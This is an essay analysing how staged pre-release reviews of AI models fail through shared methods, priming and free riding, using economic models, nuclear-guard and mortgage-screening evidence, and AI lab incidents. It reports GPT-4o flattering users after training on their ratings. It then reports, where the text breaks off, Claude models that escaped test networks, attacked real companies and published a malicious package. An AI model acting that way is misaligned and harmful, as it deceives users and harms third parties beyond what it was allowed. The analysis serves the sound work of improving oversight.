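# Independent checking in staged reviews of AI systems

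## What a staged review pipeline is, and what makes a check independent

A staged review pipeline is a series of reviews that a piece of work passes through before anyone uses it, with a different team responsible for each review. The companies that build the largest AI models run such pipelines. Before OpenAI or Anthropic releases a new model, some employees measure what the model can do, others test whether it will help with dangerous requests, and others spend hours talking to it. A committee or an executive then decides whether to release it.

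Several reviews are useful because one team will miss some faults and the next may catch them, but only if it looks. It may have reasons not to. Its managers may judge it by a *throughput measure*, a performance measure that counts work passed forward or deadlines met. It may also be *free riding*, which means doing less because other people's effort protects the same outcome. Such a team can sign off whatever arrives, and nobody will notice for a long time. The pipeline then gives about as much protection as a single review, even though it has three or four on paper.

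### From candidate to release

A *stage* is a step in which one team reviews the work, then passes it on, holds it or sends it back. A *handoff* is the transfer of the work to the next stage, along with the accompanying results and assurances. A *receiving check* is a team's own check of what the previous stage handed it, before the team builds on it. An *escape* is a fault that gets through every stage and into use. A *false hold* is sound work that a stage wrongly stops.

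In the first handoff, the people who train the model pass on a candidate, a version they think may be fit to release. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes this step for updates to GPT‑4o, a model in ChatGPT. Staff took a pre-trained model and trained it further on examples of ideal responses. They then ran reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers, reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Often they tested many small adjustments separately and then combined them into one candidate. Reviewers of the candidate therefore already had results for the separate adjustments, but those results are not enough to establish how the combined model behaves.

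Evaluators then run the candidate model through sets of questions and tasks, and pass on the scores and sometimes the transcripts behind them. Expert testers pass on their impressions. Someone condenses all this into a summary for whoever decides on release, usually with an assurance that the model is safe enough. What a team can check depends on which material it receives. A team with scores can rerun the test or ask what it left out. A team with transcripts can read a sample and see whether it agrees with the scoring. The people nearest the decision tend to have the material that is hardest to check, because they can check very little in a summary without going back to the material behind it.

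The most elaborate form of assurance is the *safety case*. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) defines it as an organised argument, backed by evidence, for why a system is safe enough to use in a particular setting. Typically the developer writes it before a major decision and an independent third party reviews it. OpenAI argued in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) that structured safety documentation should be a condition of continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run, but called full safety cases an aspiration.

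In its May 2025 account OpenAI sorted its pre-release checks into four categories:

- Offline evaluations use datasets to measure mathematics, coding, chat performance, personality and general usefulness.
- In spot checks and expert testing, experienced staff talk to the model at length and judge whether it behaves as the company's published specification asks.
- Safety evaluations mostly concern direct harm by a malicious user, and a bad result can block the launch. For potentially frontier models they extend to severe risks such as cyberattacks and bioweapons, and to red teaming, in which people inside and outside the company try to defeat the model's safeguards.
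- Small A/B tests give the candidate to a small number of users. Staff then look at thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use.

OpenAI placed the A/B test after the safety checks and gave no order for the rest. It also had tests for hallucination and deception, but used them more to track progress than to block a launch. Under the definition above, such a test is an input to another stage rather than a stage itself, because nobody can use it to hold the work. It protects users only if whoever runs that other stage reads the results.

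Anthropic's February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6 (the technical report published with the model) describes how the company decided which level of protection the model needed. Three teams, named Bio, Cyber and Takeoff Intel, tested for dangerous capabilities and reported their findings. A fourth team, Alignment Stress Testing, reviewed and criticised the report. The report and the criticism then went to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who answers for the company's safety policy, and those two made the decision. The testers ran several snapshots of the model, saved at different points in training, and as a precaution counted the scores of all of them.

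Some of the evidence in that handoff was qualitative. Opus 4.6 had roughly reached the thresholds above which benchmark results could no longer straightforwardly rule out the next level of research capability. Anthropic relied instead on qualitative impressions and a survey of 16 employees, none of whom thought the model could fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher. A later team can rerun a benchmark, but it is much less clear how it should check the opinions of 16 colleagues, beyond surveying more of them.

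The two accounts cover different subjects, since OpenAI was describing ordinary product updates and Anthropic a judgement about catastrophic risk. But Anthropic's sequence includes a team whose job is to dispute the previous team's work. OpenAI's list has more kinds of evidence, including the reactions of real users, but no such team.

Both companies have since changed their arrangements. On 24 February 2026, Anthropic issued a comprehensive rewrite of its Responsible Scaling Policy, the policy behind the Opus 4.6 review. Under the new policy, it publishes a Risk Report on its models every three to six months. Subject experts draft the report, colleagues look for weaknesses in method and gaps in the analysis, and the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer approve it. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, divides the work by phase: containing models in sandboxes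 during research, testing alignment and monitoring behaviour during internal deployment, and protecting against misuse and misalignment at scale once outsiders have access. Review also continues after release, and OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* includes post-release monitoring and investigations of serious incidents among the sources for its risk assessments.

Handoffs also happen from the review of one model to the review of another. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 rated the model's alignment risk as very low, partly because Anthropic had already given that rating to Claude Fable 5, a model at least as capable overall, and Opus 5 showed no new concerning properties. Reusing the earlier rating is a sensible way to save work, and Anthropic did run many new tests on Opus 5. But if the Fable 5 rating was wrong, some of that error carried over to the Opus 5 rating.

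### Two checks that each miss a fifth

An *independent check* is a check whose chance of missing a fault does not rise because an earlier check missed it. The definition concerns probability, and the arithmetic is short:

chance that both miss = (chance that the first misses) × (chance that the second misses, given that the first missed)

Suppose each check misses 20% of faults. Of 100 faults, 20 get past the first check. If the second check is independent, it catches 16 of those and 4 escape, so the two together miss 0.2 × 0.2 = 4%. If the second check repeats the first, it misses everything the first missed, and all 20 escape. Adding a third and a fourth check of the same sort would still let 20% through, whereas four independent checks would let through 0.16%.

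Most real pairs of checks fall between full independence and missing exactly the same faults. If the first team misses 20 of 100 faults and the second team misses 60% of those, 12 escape, which is three times the 4 that would escape if the checks were independent.

Two teams' checks may not be independent even if the teams never speak to each other, because some faults are harder to find than others. Suppose half of all faults are obvious and each team misses 5% of them, while the other half are subtle and each team misses 35%. Each team misses 20% of faults overall, but 6.25% get past both teams, rather than the 4% expected if their misses were independent, because the faults that reach the second team are mostly subtle. In the extreme case, one fault in five is of a type that neither team's tests cover, and both teams catch all the rest. Even if the teams work honestly and separately, the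 same 20% of faults get past both.

If any stage can hold a release, adding an independent check also adds false holds. Two independent checks that each wrongly stop 5% of sound work will together stop 9.75% of it, while a check and its copy will stop only 5%, so a manager who counts only delays will prefer the copy.

### Information, method and interest

Three things can push that second factor up from 20% towards 100%, and a remedy for one may do nothing for the other two.

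A checker has independence of *information* if she has not seen the earlier checker's verdict. Her check is then a *blind check*, while a check made after seeing or hearing the verdict is a *primed check*. Anthropic described the Alignment Stress Testing team's work on Opus 4.6 as an independent review. It was independent in that a separate team did it, but that team was criticising a finished report, so the check was primed. A primed check is still useful, because a critic who can see the argument may find a flaw in the reasoning that a blind tester could not. But multiplying the two teams' miss rates together would not give a valid estimate of how often both miss a problem.

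Independence of *method* means that the second checker uses different tests or different data. Without it, two blind checks share the same gaps. Shared tools can cause the same problem. Anthropic disclosed that staff under time pressure had used Opus 4.6 to debug the software that evaluated it and to analyse the results. The company did not think this a significant risk for that model, but it warned that teams may come to accept code changes they do not fully understand. An error in that code would affect every team that read the scores. In its account of external testing, OpenAI distinguishes independent evaluations of risk areas such as biosecurity from reviews of its own methodology. An independent evaluation can find a fault in the model that the company's tests do not cover, while a methodology review can help only indirectly, by getting the tests changed.

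Independence of *interest* means that the checker has no stake in the work passing. A bonus tied to the launch date is a stake, and so is a consultancy's hope of being hired again. Anthropic's rules for outside reviewers of its Risk Reports bar the reviewing organisation from having a financial interest in Anthropic. The reviewers themselves may not have a financial interest in the company or a close personal relationship with anyone who works there. However, they start from Anthropic's own report, so they are primed by it even though they have no stake in the outcome. Conversely, a colleague with the same bonus as the first checker can run a different test without having seen the first result. Proposals for third-party auditing, such as *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), touch on all three kinds of independence, since they would have auditors rely less on company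 statements, choose their own metrics and be free of commercial influence.

An organisation chart gives some evidence of whether a check is independent in interest, because it shows who reports to whom, but almost none of whether it is independent in information or method. The same chart could describe a second team that runs its own tests before opening the first team's report, or one that reads the conclusion and signs off.

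A record of past approvals is not much better. Suppose one release in five has a serious fault and the first team misses 20% of them, so that 4% of releases reach the second team with a serious fault. If a diligent second team catches 80% of those, it will hold 3.2% of releases. OpenAI made five major updates to GPT‑4o's personality and helpfulness in about a year. Over five releases, ignoring false holds, the diligent team has an 85% chance of holding nothing, compared with 100% for a team that never looks. The diligent team would have to review more than ninety releases to have a 95% chance of holding at least one, which would distinguish its record from the other team's. These figures are invented, but the problem is general: the better the first team is, the less there is for the second to find. This is why there is interest in the *seeded fault*, a known fault placed in the work on purpose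 to see whether a stage finds it.

### Not checking, and being overruled

Sometimes a faulty model reaches users because nobody checked for the fault. At other times, somebody found the fault or had good reason to suspect it, and reported it, but was overruled.

A single release can lack a check for a problem and also go ahead despite testers' doubts. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT‑4o, then withdrew it within days because the model flattered its users. No deployment evaluation had tracked sycophancy, and the company had released the update despite the doubts of some expert testers.

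Laboratories write the power to overrule into their procedures. Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a group of company leaders called the Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards. OpenAI's leadership can approve or reject the recommendations, and a board committee oversees those decisions. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported in August that the company was rewriting the framework. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer make the final decision on a Risk Report, and the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, normally learn of the decision afterwards. The board and the Trust must explicitly approve the decision when the case for going ahead depends heavily on comparison with the risks that other developers' models already pose.

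It is reasonable for someone to have the power to overrule findings, because checkers raise false alarms and each would otherwise have a veto. But treating an overruled check as a missing one causes trouble, because the two problems need different fixes. If a team did not look for faults, the company can change how managers measure the team, hide the earlier verdict from it, or plant faults for it to find. None of these helps if the team found the fault and reported it but was overruled. A rule that certain findings block release might help in that case, as might a reporting line that bypasses the person who wants to ship. Adding another reviewer would mostly give the decision-maker one more opinion to set aside.

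Two cases fall between these. A team may check properly but miss the fault because its tests were not good enough to detect it, in which case it needs better tests. Or the team may report the fault, but whoever writes the summary leaves it out. The failure is then in the handoff, because the decision-maker never heard the objection and so did not overrule anyone.

*Trace-back*, establishing which stage should have caught an escape, depends on telling these cases apart. An approval form with only a name and a date doesn't contain enough information to do that. Investigators need to know which tests the team ran, on which version of the model, what the team found, who received the finding, and what reason that person gave for going ahead. Teams have to write this down at the time, because after an escape everyone involved has a motive to remember having had doubts.

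## Working out whether a team has reason to check what it receives

A team that passes work on without checking it may be acting reasonably, given how its managers treat it. Checking takes time, holding work back may count against the team, and a missed fault mostly harms other people. Lapses are therefore partly predictable. Estimating what each team gains and loses by checking shows which teams have reason to check what they receive and which rely on their members' conscience.

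### What one team gains by checking

Suppose a team has just received some work and must either check it or pass it straight on. Seven quantities bear on the choice:

- p is the chance that the work is faulty when it arrives.
- d is the chance that the team's check finds the fault, if there is one.
- q is the chance that a later stage catches the fault if this team lets it through.
- t is the chance that the company traces an escape to this team.
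- L is the penalty the team then suffers, in money, reputation or lost promotions.
- h is the credit the team loses when it holds work, which is larger under a throughput measure.
- c is the cost of the check, mostly staff time.

If the team doesn't check, it suffers the penalty only when the work is faulty, the later stages miss the fault and the company traces the escape. Its expected penalty is p(1 − q)tL. If it does check, it pays c whatever happens. With probability p·d it finds a fault, loses h for holding the work, and avoids the penalty it would otherwise have risked. If the check misses the fault, the team is no better off than if it had not looked. So checking pays when

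p · d · [(1 − q) · t · L − h] > c

The left-hand side is the gain from checking. Suppose p = 0.05, d = 0.8, q = 0.75, t = 0.2, L = 100 and h = 2, with the cost of one check as the unit (c = 1). The check finds a fault 4% of the time. When it does, the team avoids an expected penalty of 5 (0.25 × 0.2 × 100) and loses 2 in credit, which leaves 3. The gain is 0.04 × 3 = 0.12, so the check costs about eight times as much as the team gains from it.

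| Change to the example | Gain from checking, against a cost of 1 |
|---|---|
| None | 0.12 |
| The check finds every fault (d = 1) | 0.15 |
| Holding work costs no credit (h = 0) | 0.20 |
| Twice as much of the work is faulty (p = 0.1) | 0.24 |
| The penalty doubles (L = 200) | 0.32 |
| No later stage catches anything (q = 0) | 0.72 |
| The company traces every escape to the team (t = 1) | 0.92 |
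| q = 0 and t = 1 together | 3.92 |

No single change is enough to restore checking here. Dropping the throughput measure removes the loss of credit, but the main obstacle is that the team has little to fear from an escape. The measure discourages checking more when h is large. Once h passes 5, finding a fault leaves the team worse off, so it would rather not check even if checking took no effort.

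The two changes with the largest effect also reinforce each other, because (1 − q) and t are multiplied together. As long as the team believes that later stages catch 75% of what it lets through, even perfect tracing doesn't give it enough reason to check. The last team in the pipeline has no later stage to rely on, so q = 0 and it has reason to check once the company traces 27% of escapes to it, rather than 20%. The same tracing scheme may therefore give the last team enough reason to check but not a team in the middle.

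A team decides whether to check based on its own estimate of each quantity, which can be badly out of date. An early team may estimate q at 0.75 because the next team has a reputation for thoroughness. The next team may have stopped checking because it thinks the early team sends it very little faulty work. Each belief depends on the other team's diligence, and escapes may be too rare to correct either belief. If the last team learned that nobody upstream was checking and that a fifth of the work arrived faulty, its gain from checking would be 0.2 × 0.8 × 18 = 2.88. It would then start checking without any change in its incentives.

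The estimate of q should cover only the faults that the team's own check would find. A later team with the same tests will catch nearly all of those faults if it runs the tests, but a later team with different methods may catch few of them. A team whose methods nobody else uses therefore has a stronger reason to do its own check.

The inequality leaves out false holds. If the check wrongly stops 5% of sound work and each false hold loses the team 2, the expected loss is about 0.095, which cancels most of the 0.12. Seeded faults and bounties would add terms in favor of checking, because a check could then earn something even when the work contained no real fault.

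The company's calculation is different because it bears the harm whether or not it can trace it. If an escape would do the company 10,000 in harm, the same check is worth 0.04 × 0.25 × 10,000 = 100 to it, before subtracting any loss from delay. The team gains only 0.12 because the company passes on only a small part of that harm, as L, and does so only a fifth of the time.

### When every checker adjusts to the others

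We have treated q as fixed so far, but the later teams are making the same calculation. In *Redundancy and Reliability*, Cheng (2005) works out what happens when everyone adjusts to everyone else. The four-page working paper has a model but no data, so we can learn from it what to look for, but not how large the effect is in practice.

In the model, several checkers each choose a miss rate. An error gets through only if all of them miss it, and then every one of them suffers the full penalty. Lower miss rates cost more effort, and perfection is infinitely expensive. A checker's extra care makes a difference only in the cases that all her colleagues miss. If m is the miss rate that each of n checkers chooses, she stops taking more care when

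(chance of an error) × mⁿ⁻¹ × (penalty) = marginal cost of lowering m

As a team adds checkers, each checker's care matters in fewer cases, so she takes less care. Cheng proves that each checker's miss rate, m, always rises with the number of checkers, n. The joint miss rate, mⁿ, falls only if cutting m by 1% raises the marginal effort of cutting it further by more than 1%.

Two cost functions show how much this condition matters. If reaching a miss rate of m costs −k·ln(m), each halving of the miss rate costs the same. The equilibrium condition then reduces to mⁿ = K, where n is the number of checkers and K is the share of faults a lone checker would miss. If K is 0.1, the joint miss rate stays at 10% however many checkers there are. If the cost is instead k(1/m − 1), each halving costs twice as much as the one before. Additional checkers then help, but much less than the multiplication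 in the previous section would suggest.

| Checkers | Joint miss rate if nobody relaxes | Halving always costs the same: each misses / all miss | Each halving costs twice the last: each misses / all miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% / 10% | 10% / 10% |
| 2 | 1% | 32% / 10% | 22% / 4.6% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 46% / 10% | 32% / 3.2% |

Even under the more favourable cost function, the joint rate never gets below 1%, whatever the number of checkers.

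The checks are still independent, so multiplying the miss rates gives the right answer, which is 0.32 × 0.32, or about 0.10. It would be a mistake to assume that a team's miss rate, measured while it works alone, will stay the same after the company adds a second team.

Cheng also concludes that a larger team can be less reliable than a smaller one, but there is a specific reason to doubt this.

The result assumes that all the checkers settle on the same miss rate. When marginal costs rise slowly enough to produce this result, there is also an equilibrium in which one checker works as hard as she would alone and the others do nothing. The joint miss rate is then no worse than with one checker.

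The assumption that everyone suffers the full penalty also matters. If the company divides a fixed penalty equally among the checkers, and halving the miss rate always costs the same, the joint miss rate rises to 20% with two checkers and 30% with three.

### Who does the work, and who goes first

Cheng's checkers are identical, but real teams differ in how much they care and how easily they can check. Varian's *System Reliability and Free Riding* lets them differ and considers three cases, in which reliability depends on the sum of everyone's effort, the least effort anyone makes, or the greatest.

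A staged review is close to the total-effort case when any team could find the fault. If two teams differ in how much they benefit from checking relative to the effort it takes them, the team with the higher ratio does all the checking. Even that team checks too little, because it ignores the benefit to others. It may also be the wrong team for the job, as when a release committee does the checking because it has the most to lose from a missed fault, though evaluators with the transcripts could do it with far less effort.

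Varian finds that when agents are identical, their total effort stays constant as their number grows, although the total that would be best for the group rises. This matches the constant 10% in the table above. Three checkers who took all three penalties into account would keep working until they jointly missed only 3.3%.

When each team covers a subject that nobody else covers, as with separate teams for biological and cyber risks, the result depends on the team that makes the least effort. No team can rely on another to catch its faults, but each has little reason to work harder than the least careful team, since a fault in that team's subject would ruin the release anyway. Dividing a review by subject therefore removes one kind of free riding, but it also means that no second team checks each subject.

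Varian also finds that when one agent moves first and the other can see how much effort it made, reliability is no higher than when both choose at the same time. Suppose each unit of effort lowers a team's payoff by 1, and total effort x leaves a miss rate of e⁻ˣ. A sound release adds 10 to the keen team's payoff and 5 to the less keen team's. Working alone, the keen team would stop at a miss rate of 10% and the other at 20%.

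If the less keen team goes first, it does nothing, and the keen team brings the miss rate down to 10%. If the keen team goes first, it can do the whole job for a payoff of 9 − 2.3 = 6.7, or do nothing and leave the job to the less keen team for a payoff of 8. It therefore does nothing, and the miss rate is 20%. This is why Varian advises letting the agent with the lower ratio of benefit to cost move first. In this example, a keen team that goes first would do the work itself only if it valued a sound release at about 20 or more.

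That advice depends on the second team seeing how much work the first team did, and many handoffs show only a verdict. A team that receives "no serious concerns" can't tell whether the sender spent a month or an afternoon on the question. If the first team does little work, it therefore can't count on the second to make up for it, and most of the advantage of going first disappears.

When total effort decides the outcome, Varian would fine the agent that can reduce failures most cheaply, by an amount equal to the costs that failure imposes on the others. When the lowest effort by any agent decides it, he recommends a negligence rule, under which an agent pays only if it took less care than a set standard. The negligence rule also works for total effort, so it suits a company that can't work out which team could have caught a fault most cheaply, but can specify how much checking each team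 must do and see whether the team did it.

### Rewarding one task among several

h and c are separate numbers in the inequality, but measuring a team by its throughput raises both. The team could have spent the time it used for checking on moving other work forward, so c includes the reward it gave up.

Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, provide the general theory, in which an employee divides attention among several duties and the employer can measure only some of them. In their examples, teachers paid according to pupils' test scores may neglect curiosity and creative thinking, and factory workers on piece rates may produce more goods of lower quality. In both cases, the reward affects how people divide their attention as well as how hard they work.

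When the employer can measure one task exactly and another not at all, the best reward for the measured task comes down to

value of the measured task − (value of the unmeasured task × amount of it displaced)

Suppose an hour spent moving releases forward is worth 1 to the company, an hour of checking is worth 3, and each extra hour on releases displaces half an hour of checking. The best reward for an hour of release work is then 1 − 3 × 0.5 = −0.5, so the company should if anything discourage the work it can measure. But the two tasks can also help each other. If evaluators learn how the model behaves by checking the previous team's results, and this speeds up their own tests, a reward for finished tests does less harm and may do some good.

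Their starkest result concerns a home-improvement contractor. The customer can measure whether he finishes on time but not his attention to detail, and the job is worthless without that attention. The best contract pays a fixed sum with no bonus for speed, even if the contractor doesn't mind risk. Any bonus would lead him to put all his attention into speed, because an hour spent on either takes him the same effort and only speed earns him more. With no bonus, he is willing to divide his time as the customer asks.

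This depends on people willingly doing some amount of work for a fixed wage, which seems true of most professional staff. It also qualifies the earlier example, where removing the throughput measure raised the gain only to 0.2 against a cost of 1. If more than 0.8 of that cost was credit the team could have earned elsewhere, removing the measure also brings the cost below 0.2, and the team has reason to check. If the cost was mostly hard work that the team has no staff to do, it stays close to 1 and the team still won't check. It's worth finding out which is the case before redesigning bonuses.

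In Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, each task should have one responsible person, and the employer should put easily measured tasks in one job and hard-to-measure tasks in another, with strong incentives only for the easily measured work. For a review pipeline, this suggests that the people who look for faults should be separate from those who move releases along, and should not be measured on throughput.

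The rule of one responsible person per task rests on a model in which two people's attention simply adds up, so a second person finds nothing that the first would not have found with more time. A real second checker who uses a different method can find problems that the first would have missed even with more time, so the rule is not a good argument against second checkers. A more defensible reading is that each check should have one owner. The two economists are cautious about the job-design results, and point out that an employer cannot always separate quality from output.

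### The dispute over nuclear guards

In 2004 the political scientist Scott Sagan took the case against adding checkers further. His article *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* warned that efforts to protect nuclear sites with more guards could backfire. He described three ways this could happen:

- In a common-mode failure, one fault defeats several protections at once. An added guard who secretly works for the attackers can undo the work of the others. Shared evaluation software carries the same risk in model review.
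- Shirking is free riding among the guards, as in Cheng's model.
- Overcompensation means taking bigger risks because of the added protection. Developers might submit riskier candidates because three teams will look at them, which raises p for all three.

Bunn (2004), in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, accepted that guards affect one another's performance, but replied that this shows only that the number to hire needs careful thought, not that extra guards are useless. The right number depends on how strong the effects are, and nobody had published data on that.

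Bunn showed that the best number of guards depends heavily on how shirking is modelled. In Sagan's illustration, a lone guard is 75% effective, and each added guard lowers everyone's effectiveness by 15 percentage points. If the guards succeed or fail independently, the force is most effective with two guards, at 84%, and useless with six. Bunn instead multiplied each guard's effectiveness by 0.85 for every guard added. Under the same independence assumption, the force then reaches about 92% with five guards and declines slowly after that. With a multiplier of 0.95, it climbs to nearly 100% and stays there well beyond fifteen guards. He thought multiplication more plausible than subtraction because many sites employ large guard forces, and the people who run them evidently don't believe that six guards are useless.

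Bunn also listed effects that Sagan had left out, some that weaken security and some that strengthen it. Existing guards may be overtired if a site makes them cover the extra shifts, and hurried recruitment may lower standards. Both could easily happen to a laboratory that adds a review stage before it has enough reviewers. But a larger force can require two people for every critical task, and one traitor among twenty guards does far less damage than one among five.

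Ghaffarzadegan (2008), in *How a System Backfires*, simulated a generic security system with Sagan's three mechanisms. Common-mode error made the system backfire as guards were added. Shirking made it inefficient and worsened the effect of common-mode error. Overcompensation alone did not make the system backfire, but left it more vulnerable to a common-mode error. A simulation can show only what follows from its assumptions, so this one does not supply the data Bunn found missing, but it suggests that a designer adding a stage should look first at what the new stage shares with the old ones.

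Yellman (2006), in *Redundancy in Designs*, distinguishes failures that cause other failures from failures with a common outside cause. One failure causes another when a checker primed with a colleague's mistaken verdict adopts it. Two teams that use the same defective test set can both fail because of that common outside cause.

Bunn wanted to settle the question with performance tests, in which mock attackers try to break into a site. He argued that people independent of the guards should design the tests, because guards are unlikely to take seriously the idea that they shirk. He conceded that guards know when a test is happening, which makes the tests a poor way to observe shirking.

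### Evidence from mortgage lending

Mortgage lending offers field data on a similar handoff. A lender decides how carefully to examine an applicant, makes the loan, and may then sell it to a firm that bundles loans into securities for investors, a process called securitization. If the borrower defaults, the investors bear much of the loss. Selling the loan therefore lowers the lender's t·L in the inequality, so the lender can be expected to check less.

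Comparing loans that lenders sold with loans they kept cannot easily show whether lenders check less carefully when they expect to sell, because the two groups may differ in other ways. Keys, Mukherjee and colleagues (2010), in *Did Securitization Lead to Lax Screening?*, looked for a point at which loans became easier to sell for reasons unrelated to the borrower. They argued that buyers followed a rule of thumb and were much more willing to buy a loan when the borrower's credit score was 620 or above. People with scores of 619 and 620 are almost equally creditworthy, so a jump in defaults at 620 would suggest that lenders checked less carefully where they expected to sell.

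Keys, Mukherjee and colleagues (2008) found such a jump in subprime loans, which go to borrowers with weaker credit. In an April 2008 version of their paper, the more easily sold loans defaulted around 20% more often than similar loans that were harder to sell. The effect appeared only where the risk depended on hard-to-record information about the borrower, so that a lender's effort could matter. They concluded that securitization had weakened lenders' incentive to screen borrowers.

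In a 2011 working paper, *Securitization and Moral Hazard*, Bubb and Kaufman objected that the 620 rule was meant for lenders from the start. In the 1990s Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, the two largest buyers of American mortgages, told lenders how closely to examine applicants. Freddie Mac asked for a basic review for credit scores above 660, a comprehensive one between 620 and 660, and an especially detailed one below 620. Both companies built the cutoffs into underwriting software that much of the industry used, even for loans that lenders meant to keep. On this account, lenders would check applicants above 620 less closely whether or not their loans were easier to sell.

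The two explanations make different predictions about the share of loans sold. Keys and colleagues' main dataset contained only securitized loans, so it could not show whether that share jumped at 620. Bubb and Kaufman used data that included the loans lenders kept. Among loans from 2003 to 2007 that were small enough for Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac to buy, the default rate jumped 3.3 percentage points at 620, from a base of 23.2%, while the share sold fell 0.6 points. Among larger loans, which went almost entirely to private buyers, defaults jumped 3.4 points and the share sold rose 2.0 points from 80.7%. The jumps in lending and defaults persisted in 2008 and 2009, when the private market had nearly closed.

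They then applied the same method only to loans that lenders had kept, instead of only to securitized loans. The number of loans and the default rate both jumped at a credit score of 620, with the default rate rising by 6.5 percentage points. By the original reasoning, this would prove that keeping loans makes lenders careless.

Keys and colleagues had tried to rule out this alternative by using predatory lending laws in Georgia and New Jersey, which they believed had made loans harder to sell without changing anything else. But the laws also restricted lending directly, and Bubb and Kaufman found no fall in the share of loans sold while the laws were in force. According to Bubb and Kaufman, Keys and colleagues also replied that pooling two separate markets had hidden the effect, since only private buyers followed the 620 rule. Bubb and Kaufman answered that both kinds of buyer had owned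 18% of the smaller loans at different times, and that the larger loans showed the same pattern without any pooling.

Keys, Seru and Vig (2012), in *Lender Screening and the Role of Securitization*, used data that included bank-held loans and still found an effect in subprime loans with little documentation, through both the share sold and the time it took to sell them. Bubb and Kaufman had already objected to singling out such loans, because how much documentation a lender demands is part of how carefully it checks. They had also found that the largest difference in time to sale at 620, about three weeks among the larger loans, was too small to explain the jump in defaults.

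Bubb and Kaufman have the stronger argument about the 620 cutoff, since a jump in defaults without a matching jump in sales is very hard to attribute to sales. Securitization may still have weakened screening in ways that would not show up at the cutoff, but the original paper is not proof that people check less when they pass work on. Laboratory experiments on second checkers are more useful evidence for designers of review pipelines, because the experimenter knows where the faults are.

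The data do support a narrower point about the cost of checking. Bubb and Kaufman model a lender that keeps its loans and pays a fixed cost to investigate an applicant. If the amount lent is 1, the lender investigates when p·d > c, which is the inequality above with q = 0, t = 1, L = 1 and h = 0. With d = 0.5 and a cost of 2% of the loan, it investigates applicants whose chance of default is above 4% and approves those just below without investigating. A small improvement in the incoming work can therefore end a check altogether, and the number of faults that get through then jumps, much as defaults did at 620.

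Their evidence also suggests that whoever receives the work can influence the checks made before it arrives. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac wrote their screening rules into contracts and software, and could stop buying from lenders that ignored them. Large buyers also audited loans and could make lenders take back any that broke the agreed standards, which raised t·L for the lender long after the sale.

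## Finding where checks lapsed at AI laboratories

Economists could study mortgage screening with detailed loan records. For AI laboratories, the only sources are the companies' own accounts of a few incidents and some newspaper reports based on anonymous staff. In several cases, these are enough to work out what one party handed over, what the receiver assumed, who could have checked and roughly how much work a check would have taken. They usually also show whether nobody saw the fault or somebody warned about it and was overruled.

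Motives are much harder to establish. No laboratory appears to have published how it measures its review teams' performance, for example whether an evaluator's bonus depends on launch dates. Outsiders therefore cannot put values into the inequality from the previous section, and any claim that a team skipped a check because of its incentives is an inference.

### The GPT‑4o update of April 2025

The update that made GPT‑4o sycophantic combined several changes, including some involving user feedback, memory and fresher data. Each had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately. One change added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. OpenAI believes that these ratings can favour agreeable answers, and that the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

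Reviewers did test the combined model. The offline evaluations generally looked good, and users in the A/B test seemed to like the model. Some expert testers reported that its behaviour felt slightly off, but they did not name sycophancy as the problem, and some were more worried about a change in tone and style. OpenAI had to decide whether to hold the update based only on the testers' impressions, and it launched the update because users had responded well.

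The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday staff could see that something was wrong. They changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday.

The A/B test was weaker evidence than it looked, because OpenAI judges such tests partly by the same user ratings it had just trained the model to earn. If users reward flattery, training on their ratings produces a flattering model, which then does well in a test that counts those ratings. The test's method was therefore not independent of the training, and the flattery may even have improved the update's results. OpenAI concluded that its A/B tests lacked the signals needed to reveal the problem.

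The decision still had some justification, because the testers had only a vague complaint, and a company that held every launch over one would seldom launch anything. But OpenAI has experts talk to each model because they may notice things that the automated evaluations and A/B tests miss. When they do, their impression will conflict with the metrics, so that conflict was a poor reason to discount the testers' complaint.

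A test for sycophancy would probably have taken little work. Staff could have asked the model a set of factual questions twice, the second time with the user stating a wrong answer, and counted how often the model adopted the wrong answer. OpenAI already knew about the problem. Its published specification for its models explicitly discourages sycophancy, staff had been discussing the risk in GPT‑4o for a while, and its researchers were studying related problems such as emotional reliance. But nobody had made that work part of the review before release.

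The sycophancy itself went unnoticed, though the decision-makers received a vaguer warning and overruled it. The case is weak evidence of free riding, since the teams ran the checks they were supposed to run.

OpenAI promised changes that address both problems:

- It would add sycophancy evaluations to the deployment process and improve its offline evaluations and A/B tests generally.
- It would treat hallucination, deception, reliability and personality as possible grounds for blocking a launch, even where the evidence was qualitative and the A/B results were good.
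- It would give more weight to spot checks, and in some cases let volunteers try a model before launch.
- It would announce even subtle updates and explain their known limitations.

Some evidence suggests that OpenAI kept the first promise. Its system card for GPT‑5, from August 2025, included sycophancy results that compared the new models with GPT‑4o. But a published score doesn't establish that a bad score would have stopped the launch. The second promise matters more for independent checking, and outsiders could confirm it only if OpenAI held back a model that users liked and explained why.

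### An open connection at Irregular

Irregular is a security company that builds simulated computer networks in which AI laboratories test how well their models can hack. In a capture-the-flag challenge, the model gets a fictional scenario and has to break into another machine to retrieve a hidden piece of information. The laboratories switch off their usual cyber safeguards for these tests to see what the model can do without them. This leaves the network's lack of an internet connection as the main protection for everyone else.

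In some of Irregular's tests it did have one. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), which the company published on July 30, gives its first account of the consequences. Three Claude models had reached the internet and broken into the systems of three real organisations:

- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company whose web domain matched the name of the fictional target. It extracted credentials and reached a database containing several hundred rows of production data.
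- Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public registry for Python software. Fifteen real systems installed it, and Mythos 5 used credentials from one of them to get into a security company's infrastructure.
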